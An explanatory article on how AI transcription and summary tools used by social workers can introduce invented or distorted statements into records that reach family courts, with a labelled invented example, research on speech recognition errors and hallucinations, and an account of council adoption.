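# Social workers' AI transcription tools and the risk to family justice

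## What did JUSTICE warn about, and how does a social worker's note become evidence?

In September 2026 the law reform and human rights charity JUSTICE warned that social workers' AI transcription tools were "impacting the integrity of written documents" and posed "significant risks" for family justice. The tools record or receive speech, turn it into text and usually draft a summary or an official document from it. Many local authorities, the councils that run social services in England and Wales, have given them to social workers, who would otherwise type up their visits and meetings themselves. Some of what social workers write goes before the family courts, which decide, among other things, whether a child can go on living with their parents.

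Ellen Lefley, deputy legal director of the charity JUSTICE, made the argument in a blog post on its website, according to *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*, published by the legal news site Legal Futures on 10 September. Three days later The Transparency Project, a charity that explains family court cases to the public, referred to a "briefing paper", and by November its *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) called it "research". The label matters a little because the reported argument includes no review of case files or count of errors by JUSTICE, which "research" would suggest. Lefley took findings from elsewhere, chiefly from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and reasoned from them about what a court could and could not do with a doubtful record.

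In an earlier report, *AI in our Justice System*, JUSTICE asked anyone who wants to use AI in the justice system to aim the tool at one of the system's core goals, such as fair and lawful decisions, and to take responsibility for the rule of law and human rights at every stage from design to use. Transcription tools fit these requirements awkwardly because councils buy them to save social workers' time, not for use in court, yet the text still reaches the courts.

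### Lefley's argument

The argument starts from what Lefley described as a rapid expansion of AI transcription across UK public services, including social work, over the last year or so. Lisa Harker, who leads the research organisation Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, had told a conference of family justice professionals in March that court documents "frequently contain AI-generated content". She put social workers' transcription tools first among the causes, ahead of lawyers' case searches and parents' use of ChatGPT. *Improving children's lives* (Harker, 2026) gave no figure, and probably none was available. The government was already interested by September 2025, when it published Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), a report on whether AI could relieve children's social workers of unnecessary workload.

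Speech recognition, the step that converts audio into a word-for-word transcript, is less reliable when sound is muffled or voices overlap. Many tools therefore add a large language model, an AI model trained on vast amounts of text to produce likely wording, which tidies the transcript and writes the summary. According to Lefley, the language model also fills gaps by inferring content where the audio is poor or the speakers fall silent for long stretches. Developers who build a tool this way have, in her words, "integrated a hallucination risk as a design choice". A hallucination is plausible text that an AI tool produces with no basis in what anyone said. Her point is that the language model makes both readable output and fabrication more likely. Readers of a smooth paragraph get no sign that something was made up, whereas a transcript marked "inaudible" shows them where words are missing.

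As evidence that such fabrications occur in real cases, Lefley relied on the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews with social workers, particularly one example in which a summary recorded suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) in a person who had expressed none. *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, published by BASW, the professional association for social workers, includes the worker's own account. The worker had checked the draft and knew that the client had "at no point" talked about suicide or planned it. The example shows that a tool can invent a grave statement about a client in live practice, but not that such an invention has reached a judge. Lefley did not claim that it had, and her sentence about the court begins with "if". Council evaluations of the tools mostly count hours, and a commentary on the same research by CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises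 on social care law, found almost no systematic evidence on how the tools affect the quality and fairness of decisions.

Lefley also said that the tools delete the original recording within 30 days as standard. The reporting is slightly inconsistent on how many tools do this. Legal Futures' own summary attributes gap-filling to some tools and deletion to "others", while Lefley's quoted words cover "these tools" without exception. The difference matters because the danger she describes requires both a false sentence and a missing recording in the same case. A council faces a smaller problem if its tool keeps audio for a year or leaves gaps blank. She contrasted deleting recordings with the approach in criminal justice, where the police and the Crown Prosecution Service have agreed on the importance of keeping original audio when AI does the transcribing.

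Lefley argued that without the audio, a family court would be "hamstrung" in deciding which words were authentic. She called this "potentially a fatal flaw" in the safeguards, because a court exists partly to let people challenge evidence and to correct inaccuracies, and court is where a misreported remark can have legal consequences. She gave the example of a care case in which the local authority relies on a parent's suicidal thoughts and the parent answers, "I didn't say that."

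A parent who did say what the note reports can also deny it, knowing that no authoritative recording exists to contradict the denial. Lefley used the established term "liar's dividend" for this advantage. Honest and dishonest parents look alike to the judge, who in each case has a typed note and a person who says it is wrong.

Disputes over social workers' notes are not new. The Family Justice Council, which advises on the working of the family courts, issued guidance in May 2025 on secret recordings. *Covert recordings in Family Law proceedings concerning children* (2025) reports that judges increasingly have to consider these recordings as evidence. Community Care's *Parents increasingly making covert recordings of social workers for court* says one reason parents record professionals is that they do not trust the social worker's notes of meetings, because they either never received the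 notes or disagreed with them. Lefley's argument concerns what happens when AI drafting is introduced into a relationship that already lacks trust. If the local authority's tool has deleted its audio file, the parent's recording may be the only one left of the meeting.

JUSTICE recommended system-wide discussions involving judges, practitioners, social workers, regulators and people who have been through care processes to settle the right standards for family proceedings, including how to preserve audio within the limits of data protection and storage. Lefley thought it "unrealistic" to wait for the companies that sell the tools to redesign them. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute had already asked for guidance on the use of these tools in formal proceedings.

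### Care proceedings and the threshold

All this would matter most in care proceedings, the family court cases in which a local authority asks a judge, or sometimes magistrates, for an order placing a child in its care or under its supervision. (Scotland has a separate system of children's hearings.) The local authority is the applicant and has to prove its case. The parents are respondents and qualify for legal aid whatever their income. The child is also a party, with a solicitor and a children's guardian. The guardian is a social worker, independent of the local authority, whom the court appoints to advise it on the child's interests. Guardians come from a public body called Cafcass in England and from Cafcass Cymru in Wales.

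Lawyers usually use "independent social worker" in a narrower sense, to mean a social worker from outside the local authority whom the parties instruct, with the court's permission, as an expert to assess the family. Such an expert appeared in *Cornwall County Council v M*, which a judge heard in Truro in September 2026 and The Transparency Project summarised. The council had applied for care orders for three children. At an earlier hearing the judge had found that the parents subjected two of them, and an older sibling, to extensive physical abuse. By September the eldest of the three was in long-term foster care, the second was in a residential home awaiting therapy, and the youngest, aged five, was about to move to a long-term foster home. The mother had left the country and dropped out of the case. The father, who faced criminal charges and probable deportation, wanted relatives abroad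 to bring the children up. The guardian backed the council's plans but wanted it to commit to keeping the relatives under consideration. Ordinary care cases involve the same kinds of participants, though the facts are not often so grim, and they do not always begin with separation. *BCP v a mother and others* (Howard, 2026) concerns four children, the eldest aged nine, who remained in their mother's care during a residential assessment.

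Before a court can make an order of this kind, the local authority must satisfy a legal test called the threshold, set out in section 31 of the Children Act 1989. The child must be suffering, or likely to suffer, significant harm. That harm, or the likelihood of it, must be attributable either to care that falls below what it would be reasonable to expect of a parent or to the child being beyond parental control. "Harm" covers ill-treatment and the impairment of health or development, including impairment caused by seeing or hearing someone else being ill-treated.

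Many cases depend on the word "likely". The House of Lords held in *Re H* (1996) that it means a real possibility, one that a court cannot sensibly ignore, and that the court must base such a prediction on facts the council has proved, not on suspicion. This makes fact-finding very important. At this stage the court decides which disputed events happened on the balance of probabilities, meaning that each is more likely than not to have happened. For example, a council's prediction that a mother's state of mind puts her baby at risk may depend on whether she said on a particular afternoon that she wanted to die. Suicidal thoughts would not meet the threshold by themselves, and the council would still have to show how they made significant harm to the child likely.

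If the threshold is proved, the court may make an order but does not have to. It then asks what the child's welfare requires, using the same records. A supervision order leaves the child's legal position largely as it was and gives the local authority a duty to advise and help, at first for up to a year. Under a care order, the local authority acquires parental responsibility alongside the parents, can decide where the child lives, and can limit how far the parents exercise their own responsibility. The order lasts until the child turns 18 unless a court ends it sooner. If the local authority plans adoption, it needs a further order under the Adoption and Children Act 2002, and the adoption that may follow ends the legal tie between the child and the birth parents. Harker, an adoptive parent, spoke of decisions with "life-long consequences".

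A note can also influence a case before anyone has tested it. While a case is running, the court may make an interim care order, for which it needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the threshold is met. Judges often make these decisions within days or weeks of the application, mainly on the papers and before anyone has cross-examined the social worker who wrote them.

### From home visit to court bundle

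In an imaginary case, a social worker visits a mother of two on 3 March after a school has raised a concern. Section 47 of the Children Act obliges the local authority to make enquiries when it has reasonable cause to suspect significant harm, and home visits are a large part of those enquiries. The social worker puts a phone on the kitchen table with the transcription tool running. Talking about the baby's nights, the mother says she is worn out and just wants it to stop. Then the baby screams and drowns out her next few words. The tool later produces a draft visit note that includes the sentence "Mum is exhausted and reported thoughts of not wanting to be here."

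The only safeguard at this stage is human review, often called having a "human in the loop". Councils expect the social worker to check and correct the draft before it goes on file. A worker who reads the note that afternoon will probably remember the crying baby and delete the sentence, much as the worker in the Ada Lovelace Institute's example did. But CASCAIDr described staff who skim AI drafts and paste them into the case system. If that happens here, the sentence enters the case record, the local authority's official file of notes, assessments and plans about the family, with the same standing as everything else in the file.

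In late April a social worker, either the same one or a colleague who never met the mother, uses the notes to complete an assessment of the children's needs. The sentence about not wanting to be here becomes "Ms K has disclosed suicidal ideation." The new version is shorter and more professional, but "disclosed" makes a half-heard remark sound like a deliberate admission. Somebody then adds "3 March: mother disclosed suicidal ideation" to the chronology, the dated list of significant events.

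By the middle of June the council has decided to go to court. Practice Direction 12A, the procedural code for these cases, requires it to file a set of documents with its application, including the chronology, the current assessments on which it relies, a care plan and a statement from the social worker. The statement is formal evidence. The social worker signs a declaration that its contents are true and may have to defend them in the witness box. In the statement, the mother now "has a history of suicidal ideation", though this claim comes from a single afternoon. The council's lawyer draws on the statement for the threshold document, which lists the facts the council says it can prove. In that document, the mother's mental health "places the children at risk of significant physical and emotional harm".

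All of these go into the court bundle, the indexed set of papers that the judge and the lawyers work from, along with documents written by other people. A psychologist who assesses the mother reads the papers first and mentions the suicidal ideation in the background section of the report. The guardian reads the statement and the psychologist's report, and mentions the suicidal ideation again. A judge preparing for the hearing may therefore read the same allegation in the assessment, the chronology, the statement, the threshold document, the psychologist's report and the guardian's analysis. All six mentions come from one sentence that nobody in the kitchen said, though they look like separate pieces of support.

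In the policy brief *When AI Starts Writing the Record*, the consultant Stephen Hall (2026) calls an account that moves through services and reviews like this a "travelling account". He argues that the tool's accuracy is only part of the matter, and that the account should still preserve who said what and what somebody inferred. The brief is one man's argument and offers no data on how often such detail disappears, but the distinction is useful here. None of the copying in the example needs AI. Social workers copied sentences forward and sharpened them long before they had transcription tools, and a tired worker taking notes by hand could have misheard the mother just as badly. But that mishearing would at least be the honest impression of someone who was in the room and can explain in court how it arose, whereas no one formed the impression that the tool wrote down.

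The mother will probably first read the sentence in one of these later documents. Under Practice Direction 12A, the council's records of its key discussions with a family do not go to the court automatically; another party has to ask for them. If her solicitor asks, the council can produce the visit note of 3 March, which is the tool's draft as the social worker approved it. The tool, on a 30-day setting, deleted the audio on 2 April, before the assessment was finished and more than two months before the council applied to the court. Checking the note against what was said therefore depends on the social worker's memory. The Transparency Project pointed out that a social worker giving evidence months later may find it hard to recognise the AI's written version of a meeting, especially if they did not review it at the time.

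## How does a tool turn a conversation into a record, and where can false text enter?

The false sentence in the imaginary visit of 3 March could have entered at several points, because an AI transcription tool is usually a chain of programs. One finds the speech in a recording, another turns it into words, and another works out who was talking. A large language model then tidies the wording and drafts the note. It generally works from the text alone, so it cannot check a doubtful word against the recording. The social worker edits the draft and pastes it into the council's case system.

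The tools can produce a verbatim transcript or a summary, which are very different texts. A verbatim transcript records the words in order, including hesitations and false starts, and anyone with the audio can check it line by line. A summary is new prose that selects and rewords what was said, so many of its sentences match no single moment in the recording. Parker (2025) points out in *Transcribing trust* that "transcription" may be becoming a misnomer, since many of the tools also summarise, write reports or support decisions. Parker, who works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, expects mistakes in a summary to be harder to spot than mistakes in a transcript, and possibly more damaging.

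### An invented exchange

The following invented exchange fills in what the mother said in the kitchen on 3 March. The social worker asks how the nights are going. "He's up every hour," the mother says. "I'm worn out. I just want it to stop." The baby starts to scream, and she adds underneath the noise, "His dad's not been here all week."

The phone on the table picks up less than that. The speech recognition program misses the first two and last two words of her final remark and mistakes "been" for "be", which leaves "I'm worn out I just want it to stop not be here". The developer has instructed the language model to produce readable English, so it changes the fragment to "I just want it to stop and not be here." The model then writes "Mum is exhausted and reported thoughts of not wanting to be here" under the parental mental health heading in the council's template.

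The recogniser made five word errors, the clean-up added an "and", and the summary paraphrased a sentence that by then did sound suicidal. None of these steps was drastic, but the note no longer mentions the father's absence, which was what she was complaining about.

### Recording and speech detection

A phone on a kitchen table records the television and the other children along with the parent. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested eleven speech recognition systems in October and November 2026, including products from Google, OpenAI, Zoom and Meta. They work for a company that makes dictation software. Most of their English results come from one colleague reading scripts aloud, so the results are a better guide to how systems fail than to how often a social worker would see a failure. To test background noise, they used public recordings of audiobook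 sentences played in a room and picked up by a distant microphone. When several other people were talking, the systems' error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%, and most of the errors were missing words.

A speech detector often selects the parts of the recording that contain talking, and the recogniser processes only those parts. If the detector classes quiet speech as silence, those words never reach the recogniser. Mansoor and colleagues measured this on sixteen whispered messages using Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released publicly. Whisper's error rate was 10.1% when it received all the audio. The rate rose to 51.4% when a detector called Silero first removed what it classed as silence, but was 10.7% with a different detector, TEN.

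People sometimes lower their voices during home visits, for instance when a partner is in the next room. A tool with the wrong detector could miss the most important thing said during the visit, and the reader might see no sign that anything was missing. In the same whispering test, two AssemblyAI models cut off the last three or more words of four of the sixteen messages.

Leaving silence in the recording can produce false text. OpenAI's hosted version of the recogniser, Whisper-1, produced text for all ten clips in which nobody spoke, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching." The testers removed this text by cutting the audio at pauses and withholding the segments without speech, but the error rate on whispered messages then rose from 7.7% to 23.4%.

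### Speech recognition and word error rate

Speech recognition needs two components, according to a University of York account of research on police interviews. A phonetic model covers the sounds of the language, and a lexical model covers how sounds combine into words and words into phrases. The system then calculates the most probable sequence of words for the sounds it receives, which is how it copes with bad audio. If a cough covers "kettle" in "put the kettle on", the surrounding words make "kettle" much more likely than any other word, and the system will nearly always get it right.

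The tool goes wrong when a speaker says something less predictable. In *Written evidence (POL0002)* to a House of Lords committee, Harrington, a linguist at York who studies transcripts in criminal justice, described a speaker who began "He does a cooki-", broke off and continued "he does cooking now". The system transcribed this as "He does a cookie. He is cooking now", adding a cookie the speaker hadn't mentioned. Harrington thinks errors like this, which make sense and sound about right, are probably the hardest for a checker to find.

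The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word and an insertion is an extra word. Suppose a father speaks 200 words about an argument with his son, including "I did not hit him", and the recogniser's only mistake is to drop "not". The word error rate is 1/200, or 0.5%, which is lower than any of the eleven systems in Mansoor and colleagues' comparison averaged on any of the English tests. But the transcript now contains a false confession, "I did hit him". Harrington warned the committee about the low error rates that suppliers advertise, which do not reflect how serious each error is.

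The error rate also depends on the length of the conversation. In the invented exchange, the recogniser made five errors in the last sixteen words the mother spoke, a rate of 31%. If those were the only errors in a visit of 6,000 words, the rate would be less than 0.1%.

Two systems with similar error rates on one kind of speech can perform very differently on another. When a colleague of Mansoor et al. read messages aloud in a quiet room, Zoom's recogniser had an error rate of 7.4% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe 7.3%. On whispered messages, Zoom's rate rose to 34.7%, mainly because it left out 28% of the words, while OpenAI's was 8.8%. A council that compared the systems only on the first set of recordings would have missed this difference.

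### Text that nobody spoke

Whisper has two main parts: an encoder that turns a stretch of sound into numbers, and a decoder that uses those numbers to produce text a piece at a time. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) describes the decoder as a language model conditioned on the audio. Clear sound largely determines the text, but when the sound is faint or absent, the decoder relies on patterns it learned in training and still produces fluent sentences, as it was trained to do. The same process can restore a word obscured by a cough, such as "kettle", or insert a sentence where nobody spoke.

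Zolkepli cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio, and 38% of these inventions were harmful in some way, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused for longer. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts", though hospitals had already adopted a tool based on it.

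Newer studies have tested more systems and counted invented text in different kinds of audio. Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 on silence and non-speech sounds. It is no longer the most accurate recogniser, but people still download it about 4.6 million times a month. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports results for several newer recognisers on noise-only files. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) paid annotators to listen to real speech from companies' earnings calls and mark any text with no counterpart in the audio. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports results for recognisers built around large language models on standard test recordings.

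| Recognisers | Audio | Clips with invented text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 42 clips of silence | 61.9% | Zolkepli |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1,168 clips of sounds other than speech | 89.9% | Zolkepli |
| Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR, FunASR | Noise only | 25.2% to 29.3% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |
| Four versions of Whisper, three Nvidia models | 3,611 difficult clips of real speech | 21.4% to 43.8% | Barański and colleagues |
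| Language-model-based recognisers, including Qwen3-ASR | Standard English test recordings | 0.007% to 0.014% | *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* |

The figures differ by a factor of several thousand, and the choice of audio explains much of this. Barański and colleagues picked clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so their percentages don't estimate everyday performance. Standard test recordings are biased the other way because they are mostly clean speech. The choice of clips also affects results for silence and noise. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), an earlier test found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of inputs without speech, less than half of Zolkepli's figure for non-speech sounds.

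Home visits probably fall somewhere between the extremes. Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from each of several collections for two unmistakable signs of failure: long runs of repeated text, and words where a detector found no speech. In a collection of carefully read speech, one clip (0.01%) showed these signs. In spontaneous meetings recorded with distant microphones, 235 clips (2.94%) did. Those meetings are the closest match to a home visit recorded on a phone on a kitchen table. The search would have missed an invented phrase in the middle of real speech. The Ministry of Justice (2026) similarly found, in its own work on foreign-language audio, that tools that do well on standard benchmarks do not always do as well on operational recordings.

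Most inventions are short and ordinary. In Barański and colleagues' data, each model's ten most common phrases made up on average 55% of its inventions, including "thank you", "okay" and "yeah". A stray "yeah" that would only be clutter in an earnings call becomes an admission after the question "Have you ever thought about hurting him?" Barański and colleagues also had another AI model, GPT-4o mini, grade the inventions by severity, and it classed more than a quarter as severe distortions of meaning even for the recognisers with the mildest errors. Some inventions appeared in clips with a word error rate as low as 6.25%, so a low error rate does not rule them out.

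### Accents, children and other languages

Speech recognisers make more errors for some speakers than for others. The University of York study compared three commercial systems on Standard Southern British English and West Yorkshire English. The systems made more errors on the Yorkshire speech, and most of these were substitutions. Harrington's examples include "it's a bit cut and chop with staff", which became "it's bitter cutting chocolate stuff". Any reader would notice that error. But another speaker's "muddy" became "moody", which a social worker could easily miss in a note about a child.

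Harrington's work on police interviews dates from 2023, and recognisers have improved since, so the gap between accents may now be smaller. Individual voices can still cause errors. In a more recent test, Whisper got 30% of the words wrong for one speaker who mumbled. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) gives results for people with dysarthria, whose speech is unclear because of a physical or neurological condition. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average error rate below 1% on mildly affected speech, about 18% on moderately affected speech and 60% on severely affected speech. Two specialist suppliers, AssemblyAI and Deepgram, had similar results. A system that transcribes the social worker almost perfectly could therefore garble most of what a parent with a serious speech impairment says.

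There is little evidence on how well these tools transcribe children. Harrington told the committee that speech recognisers generally perform worse on children's speech but gave no figure, and Mansoor and colleagues' comparison has no separate results for children. The gap matters because a child's account is often what a social worker most needs to record correctly.

A family may also use more than one language in a visit. Mansoor and colleagues joined clips of English to clips of another language and set the transcription systems to English only. Google's Gemini recogniser, Deepgram and their own installation of Whisper lost the other language in 86% to 99% of these recordings, while two OpenAI services and Meta's recogniser lost it in no more than 20%. The joins were artificial, with a change of speaker at each one, so natural conversation might give different figures. Some losses were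 hard to see because the system replaced the missing speech with an English translation or similar-sounding syllables instead of leaving a gap. Systems also did badly on some languages when no other language was spoken. On Emirati Arabic, every system had an error rate of at least 48.8%.

### Speaker labels and clean-up

To show who said what, the software groups stretches of speech by voice and labels them "Speaker 1", "Speaker 2" and so on. The typical error is to attribute one person's words to another. If a grandmother says "she can't cope with him" and the label is wrong, the transcript shows the mother talking about somebody else, or the social worker giving an opinion. Word error rate does not measure this, so a transcript with every word correct and every speaker wrong has an error rate of 0%.

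Recognisers make more mistakes when people talk over each other. Harrington has seen them leave out both the overlapping words and the remarks on either side, which a human listener could hear easily. *AHELM* (2025), a broad evaluation of AI models that handle sound, included dialogue from television comedies. Whisper-1 transcribed all of it but did not identify the speakers. OpenAI's newer GPT-4o Transcribe often produced incomplete transcripts of the same material, which can contain long pauses. Neither system would be much use for transcribing a tense conversation between a social worker and three relatives.

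Clean-up happens after recognition or as part of it. By default, Gemini's recogniser and one from the company ElevenLabs write down fillers, repeats and false starts, but each has a setting that removes them. Mansoor and colleagues tested the effect of this setting by scoring each transcript twice, once against the script the reader meant to deliver and once against the words the reader spoke. The setting cut Gemini's error rate in the quiet room from 6.9% to 3.9% when measured against the script. There was no such gain when measured against the spoken words, where the rate was 3.7% without clean-up and 4.6% with it, a difference small enough to be chance.

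Recording what a speaker meant rather than their exact words works for an email, but is questionable for a record that may become evidence. If a parent says "I left him, no, I didn't leave him, my sister was there", a clean transcript may well keep only the correction. A judge relying on that transcript could not consider whether the slip mattered.

### From transcript to summary

Summarising changes the text more than any earlier step. The language model selects what goes in the note, puts it under the template's headings and phrases it in the style of a professional document. Even when every word of the transcript is correct, the model can easily drop spoken qualifications such as "I think" or "my sister reckons", so that a worry or a piece of hearsay reads as fact in the summary.

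Summaries can also differ in tone depending on the person's gender. The London School of Economics' *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) describes an experiment by Sam Rickman, one of its researchers. Rickman took real case notes about 617 adults who used social care, made a second version of each with the person's gender swapped, and had language models summarise both, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries. Since the two versions differed only in gender, any consistent difference within the pairs had to come from the model.

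Google's Gemma model used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often in its summaries about men, and it was more likely to leave out a woman's needs or describe them in milder terms. In one pair of summaries that Parker quotes, "Mr Jones" was "unable to access the community", while "Mrs Jones", with the same notes, was "able to manage her daily activities" despite her problems with mobility and memory. Meta's Llama 3, a model of the same generation, showed no such difference in language.

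The experiment used written notes about adults' long-term care, not recordings of parents, and both models are now old, so its results do not show that the tools social workers use today are biased against mothers. Even if one were, the effect in a family case could go in either direction, since playing down a mother's difficulties might deprive her of support or make her look safer than she is. But the experiment does show why this kind of error is so hard to catch. A social worker reading the summary of Mrs Jones would find nothing false in it. They could see the bias only by comparing it with a summary of an otherwise identical Mr Jones, which they would not have in practice.

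### Editing and pasting

The social worker is supposed to catch the tool's errors when editing the draft, but laboratory research suggests that this is difficult even with the recording available. Harrington's group gave people a recording and a machine transcript of it, and asked them to find and correct the errors. The speaker had said "But yeah, no" where the transcript had "Yeah I know". Only 40% of the participants corrected this error, which turns a denial into an acknowledgement. Harrington attributes such misses partly to priming, in which people who have read the words expect to hear them and then do. A social worker who checks a draft from memory has no recording to compare it with.

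Software might help by flagging doubtful passages, but it is not yet good at this. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tried on Whisper's output used the recogniser's internal states. It found 58.5% of the clips with invented text, and nearly half of its alarms were false. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors that use only the text get worse without a correct transcript to compare against, which social workers do not have.

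If the social worker pastes only the finished summary into the case system, the transcript, the speaker labels and any warning about poor audio stay in the tool. The next reader sees a typed paragraph with the social worker's name on it.

### Is the risk a "design choice"?

Whisper can produce a sentence from silence before any separate language model processes the text, so removing the summariser and keeping the transcript would not remove the risk. Lefley, as quoted by Legal Futures, attributed the risk to the large language model. She was right that filling gaps leads to invented text, but her account of where this happens was slightly too narrow.

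The word "choice" is fairly accurate, since developers can considerably reduce the amount of invented text. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) adjusted Whisper large-v3's internal signals as it ran. This cut the share of non-speech clips with invented text from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. The redesigned recogniser in *Whisper-Aware LLM* produced text on 4.5% of noise-only files, against at least 25% for the systems it was compared with.

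Training a tool to avoid inventing text can also make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that a Malaysian company had trained partly on audio without speech. It produced words on 16.7% of the silent clips, compared with 61.9% for the original. But when the clips contained real phrases, it recovered only 41.1% of them, compared with 69.8% for the original. A tool like that would attribute fewer invented words to a parent but omit more of what the parent said. Zolkepli then trained Whisper on both silence and spoken versions of the phrases it tends to invent. The best result produced words on only 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the real phrases, but it still produced words on nearly half of a larger set of real recordings without voices. Developers can therefore reduce invented text without losing more real speech, though nobody has eliminated the problem.

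It is harder to say which social work tools operate as Lefley described. Parker named three that councils can use: Magic Notes, a commercial product from Beam; Minute, which the government's i.AI team built for local authorities; and Microsoft's general-purpose Copilot. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*, a separate publication with the same title as Parker's article, explains that some transcription tools use foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) while others use older algorithms or statistical methods. LSE noted in August 2025 that it was unclear which models councils were using. The documented settings for Gemini and ElevenLabs show that suppliers offer a choice between verbatim text and text tidied by removing words such as "um", but this is not evidence that any tool has a setting that fills silences.

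The company whose name is on the tool may not have made the original choice either. In 2024 Fortune reported that Microsoft and Oracle offered Whisper on their cloud platforms, where thousands of other businesses could build on it. A firm that makes a social work tool from such parts inherits their behaviour. But it still decides which recogniser to buy, how to handle silence, and whether the language model may complete a broken sentence or must leave the word "inaudible" where the baby's screaming drowned out the speech.

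## Why have councils adopted these tools, and what do social workers gain?

Councils want these tools to cut paperwork, which takes up most of a social worker's week. In a BASW survey of 350 social workers, reported by Research in Practice, an average 45-hour week included 29 hours of computer work or paperwork and 11 hours (about a quarter) of face-to-face contact with children, parents and carers. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, put the share of time spent with families lower, at around 20%. Almost a third of those surveyed by BASW spent no time on reflective practice, which means thinking over their cases and their own part in them.

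Staff shortages make the paperwork harder to complete. In a larger BASW survey in 2023, 65% of social workers said they could not finish their work in their contracted hours, and 47% named staffing levels among the biggest challenges in their workplace. In 2022, Josh MacAlister's independent review of children's social care recommended more support staff, less unnecessary paperwork and better technology. Technology has probably been the easiest of the three for councils with no spare money. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 people, mostly social workers, across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* lists tight finances, too few staff and too much administration as the pressures the researchers found behind adoption.

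### The tools and how many councils use them

Beam built Magic Notes for its own caseworkers and launched it in 2023, according to Social Enterprise UK's *Public backs use of Beam's AI tool in social care*. The tool produces a transcript and summary, suggests actions, and follows prompts the council has agreed. Beam's *Service Definition Document* (2026) presents copying and pasting the text by hand as an advantage, because it avoids a complicated link with the council's case system and keeps a person "in the loop".

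Microsoft did not design Copilot for social work, so a council has to adapt it. Potter (2026), in *How Microsoft AI Can Save 225,000 Social Care Hours Annually*, described how Lancashire County Council did this. Social workers record their visit notes in Microsoft Teams, and Copilot turns them into case documents using prompts that the council designed with frontline staff around its existing templates. The government has tried out its own tool, Minute, in social care with the Local Government Association. The companies that supply councils' case systems are also developing tools, as Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute explained in a webinar for CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care and protection. CELCIS published the transcript as *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

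The usual figure for adoption is 85 councils, which covers only Magic Notes. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reported it in February 2025. A year later, CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 85 as the number of local authorities using any AI transcription tool. Beam, which makes Magic Notes, now claims more than 130 UK local authorities as customers. Great Britain has just over 200 councils that run social services, so Magic Notes has probably reached more than half of them, although some of Beam's customers could be district councils, which have no social workers. The total for all tools must be higher because some councils use only Copilot or Minute.

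A council can also be on Beam's list while using the tool in only part of its work. Newcastle City Council's published record, for example, describes use in adult social care, for up to 6,000 hours of recorded conversation over 12 months. None of these counts separates out children's services, whose notes are most likely to reach a family court.

### Dumfries and Galloway

Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, told the same webinar how his council came to use Magic Notes. The area is large and rural, and the council struggles to recruit and keep social workers. Morgan's service first studied how its frontline children and families staff spent their time. On average, they worked nine hours a week beyond their paid hours. They spent more than a day a week travelling and about a third of their time on administration.

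Morgan first considered hiring more administrative workers, but he had no budget and would have had to cut frontline posts to pay for them. Then he saw a demonstration of Magic Notes. His head of IT, who was used to more traditional products such as Copilot, was less enthusiastic but wanted to try something. They ran a pilot in the adult support and protection team, which Morgan chose because its work was complex and required by law, and because it had many vacancies.

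According to Morgan, the pilot team saved "up to nine hours a week on average" on administrative duties. "Up to" implies a maximum and "on average" a typical value, so nine hours could be either. He said the figure was based on staff reports and data but did not describe the data. The saving is also not directly comparable with the nine hours of unpaid overtime, because the overtime figure came from children's social workers and the saving from an adult team.

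The council then extended the tool to all of its social work. By the webinar in February 2026, it was nine or ten months into the rollout, and children's social workers were using the tool for any kind of meeting, from planning meetings with other agencies to a chat with a child about school. Morgan had made training compulsory and put 1,100 staff through it, but he kept using the tool optional because he wanted people to gain confidence by watching colleagues. About 300 of those trained, or 27%, had become regular users. They are probably the people the tool helps most, so multiplying the pilot's saving by 1,100 would overstate the total saving.

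Whoever makes a note must edit it, take responsibility for it and copy it into the case system. First-line managers then check that records are personal to the child or family and "don't look as though they've been developed by artificial Intelligence". This check may well improve the writing, but a manager who was not at the meeting can approve a natural-sounding note without knowing whether it is accurate.

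Morgan planned to repeat the original time study once the tool had been in full use for 12 months. That would be better evidence than the pilot because it would show where the saved hours went. It would still be a before-and-after comparison, so a change in vacancies or caseloads could raise or lower the result.

### How much time do the tools save?

Most of the social workers the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed said the tools saved them time, but the amount varied widely. Some had halved the time they spent producing documents, which could mean several hours a week, while others saved "two or three minutes here or there". A few saved nothing once they had checked the draft.

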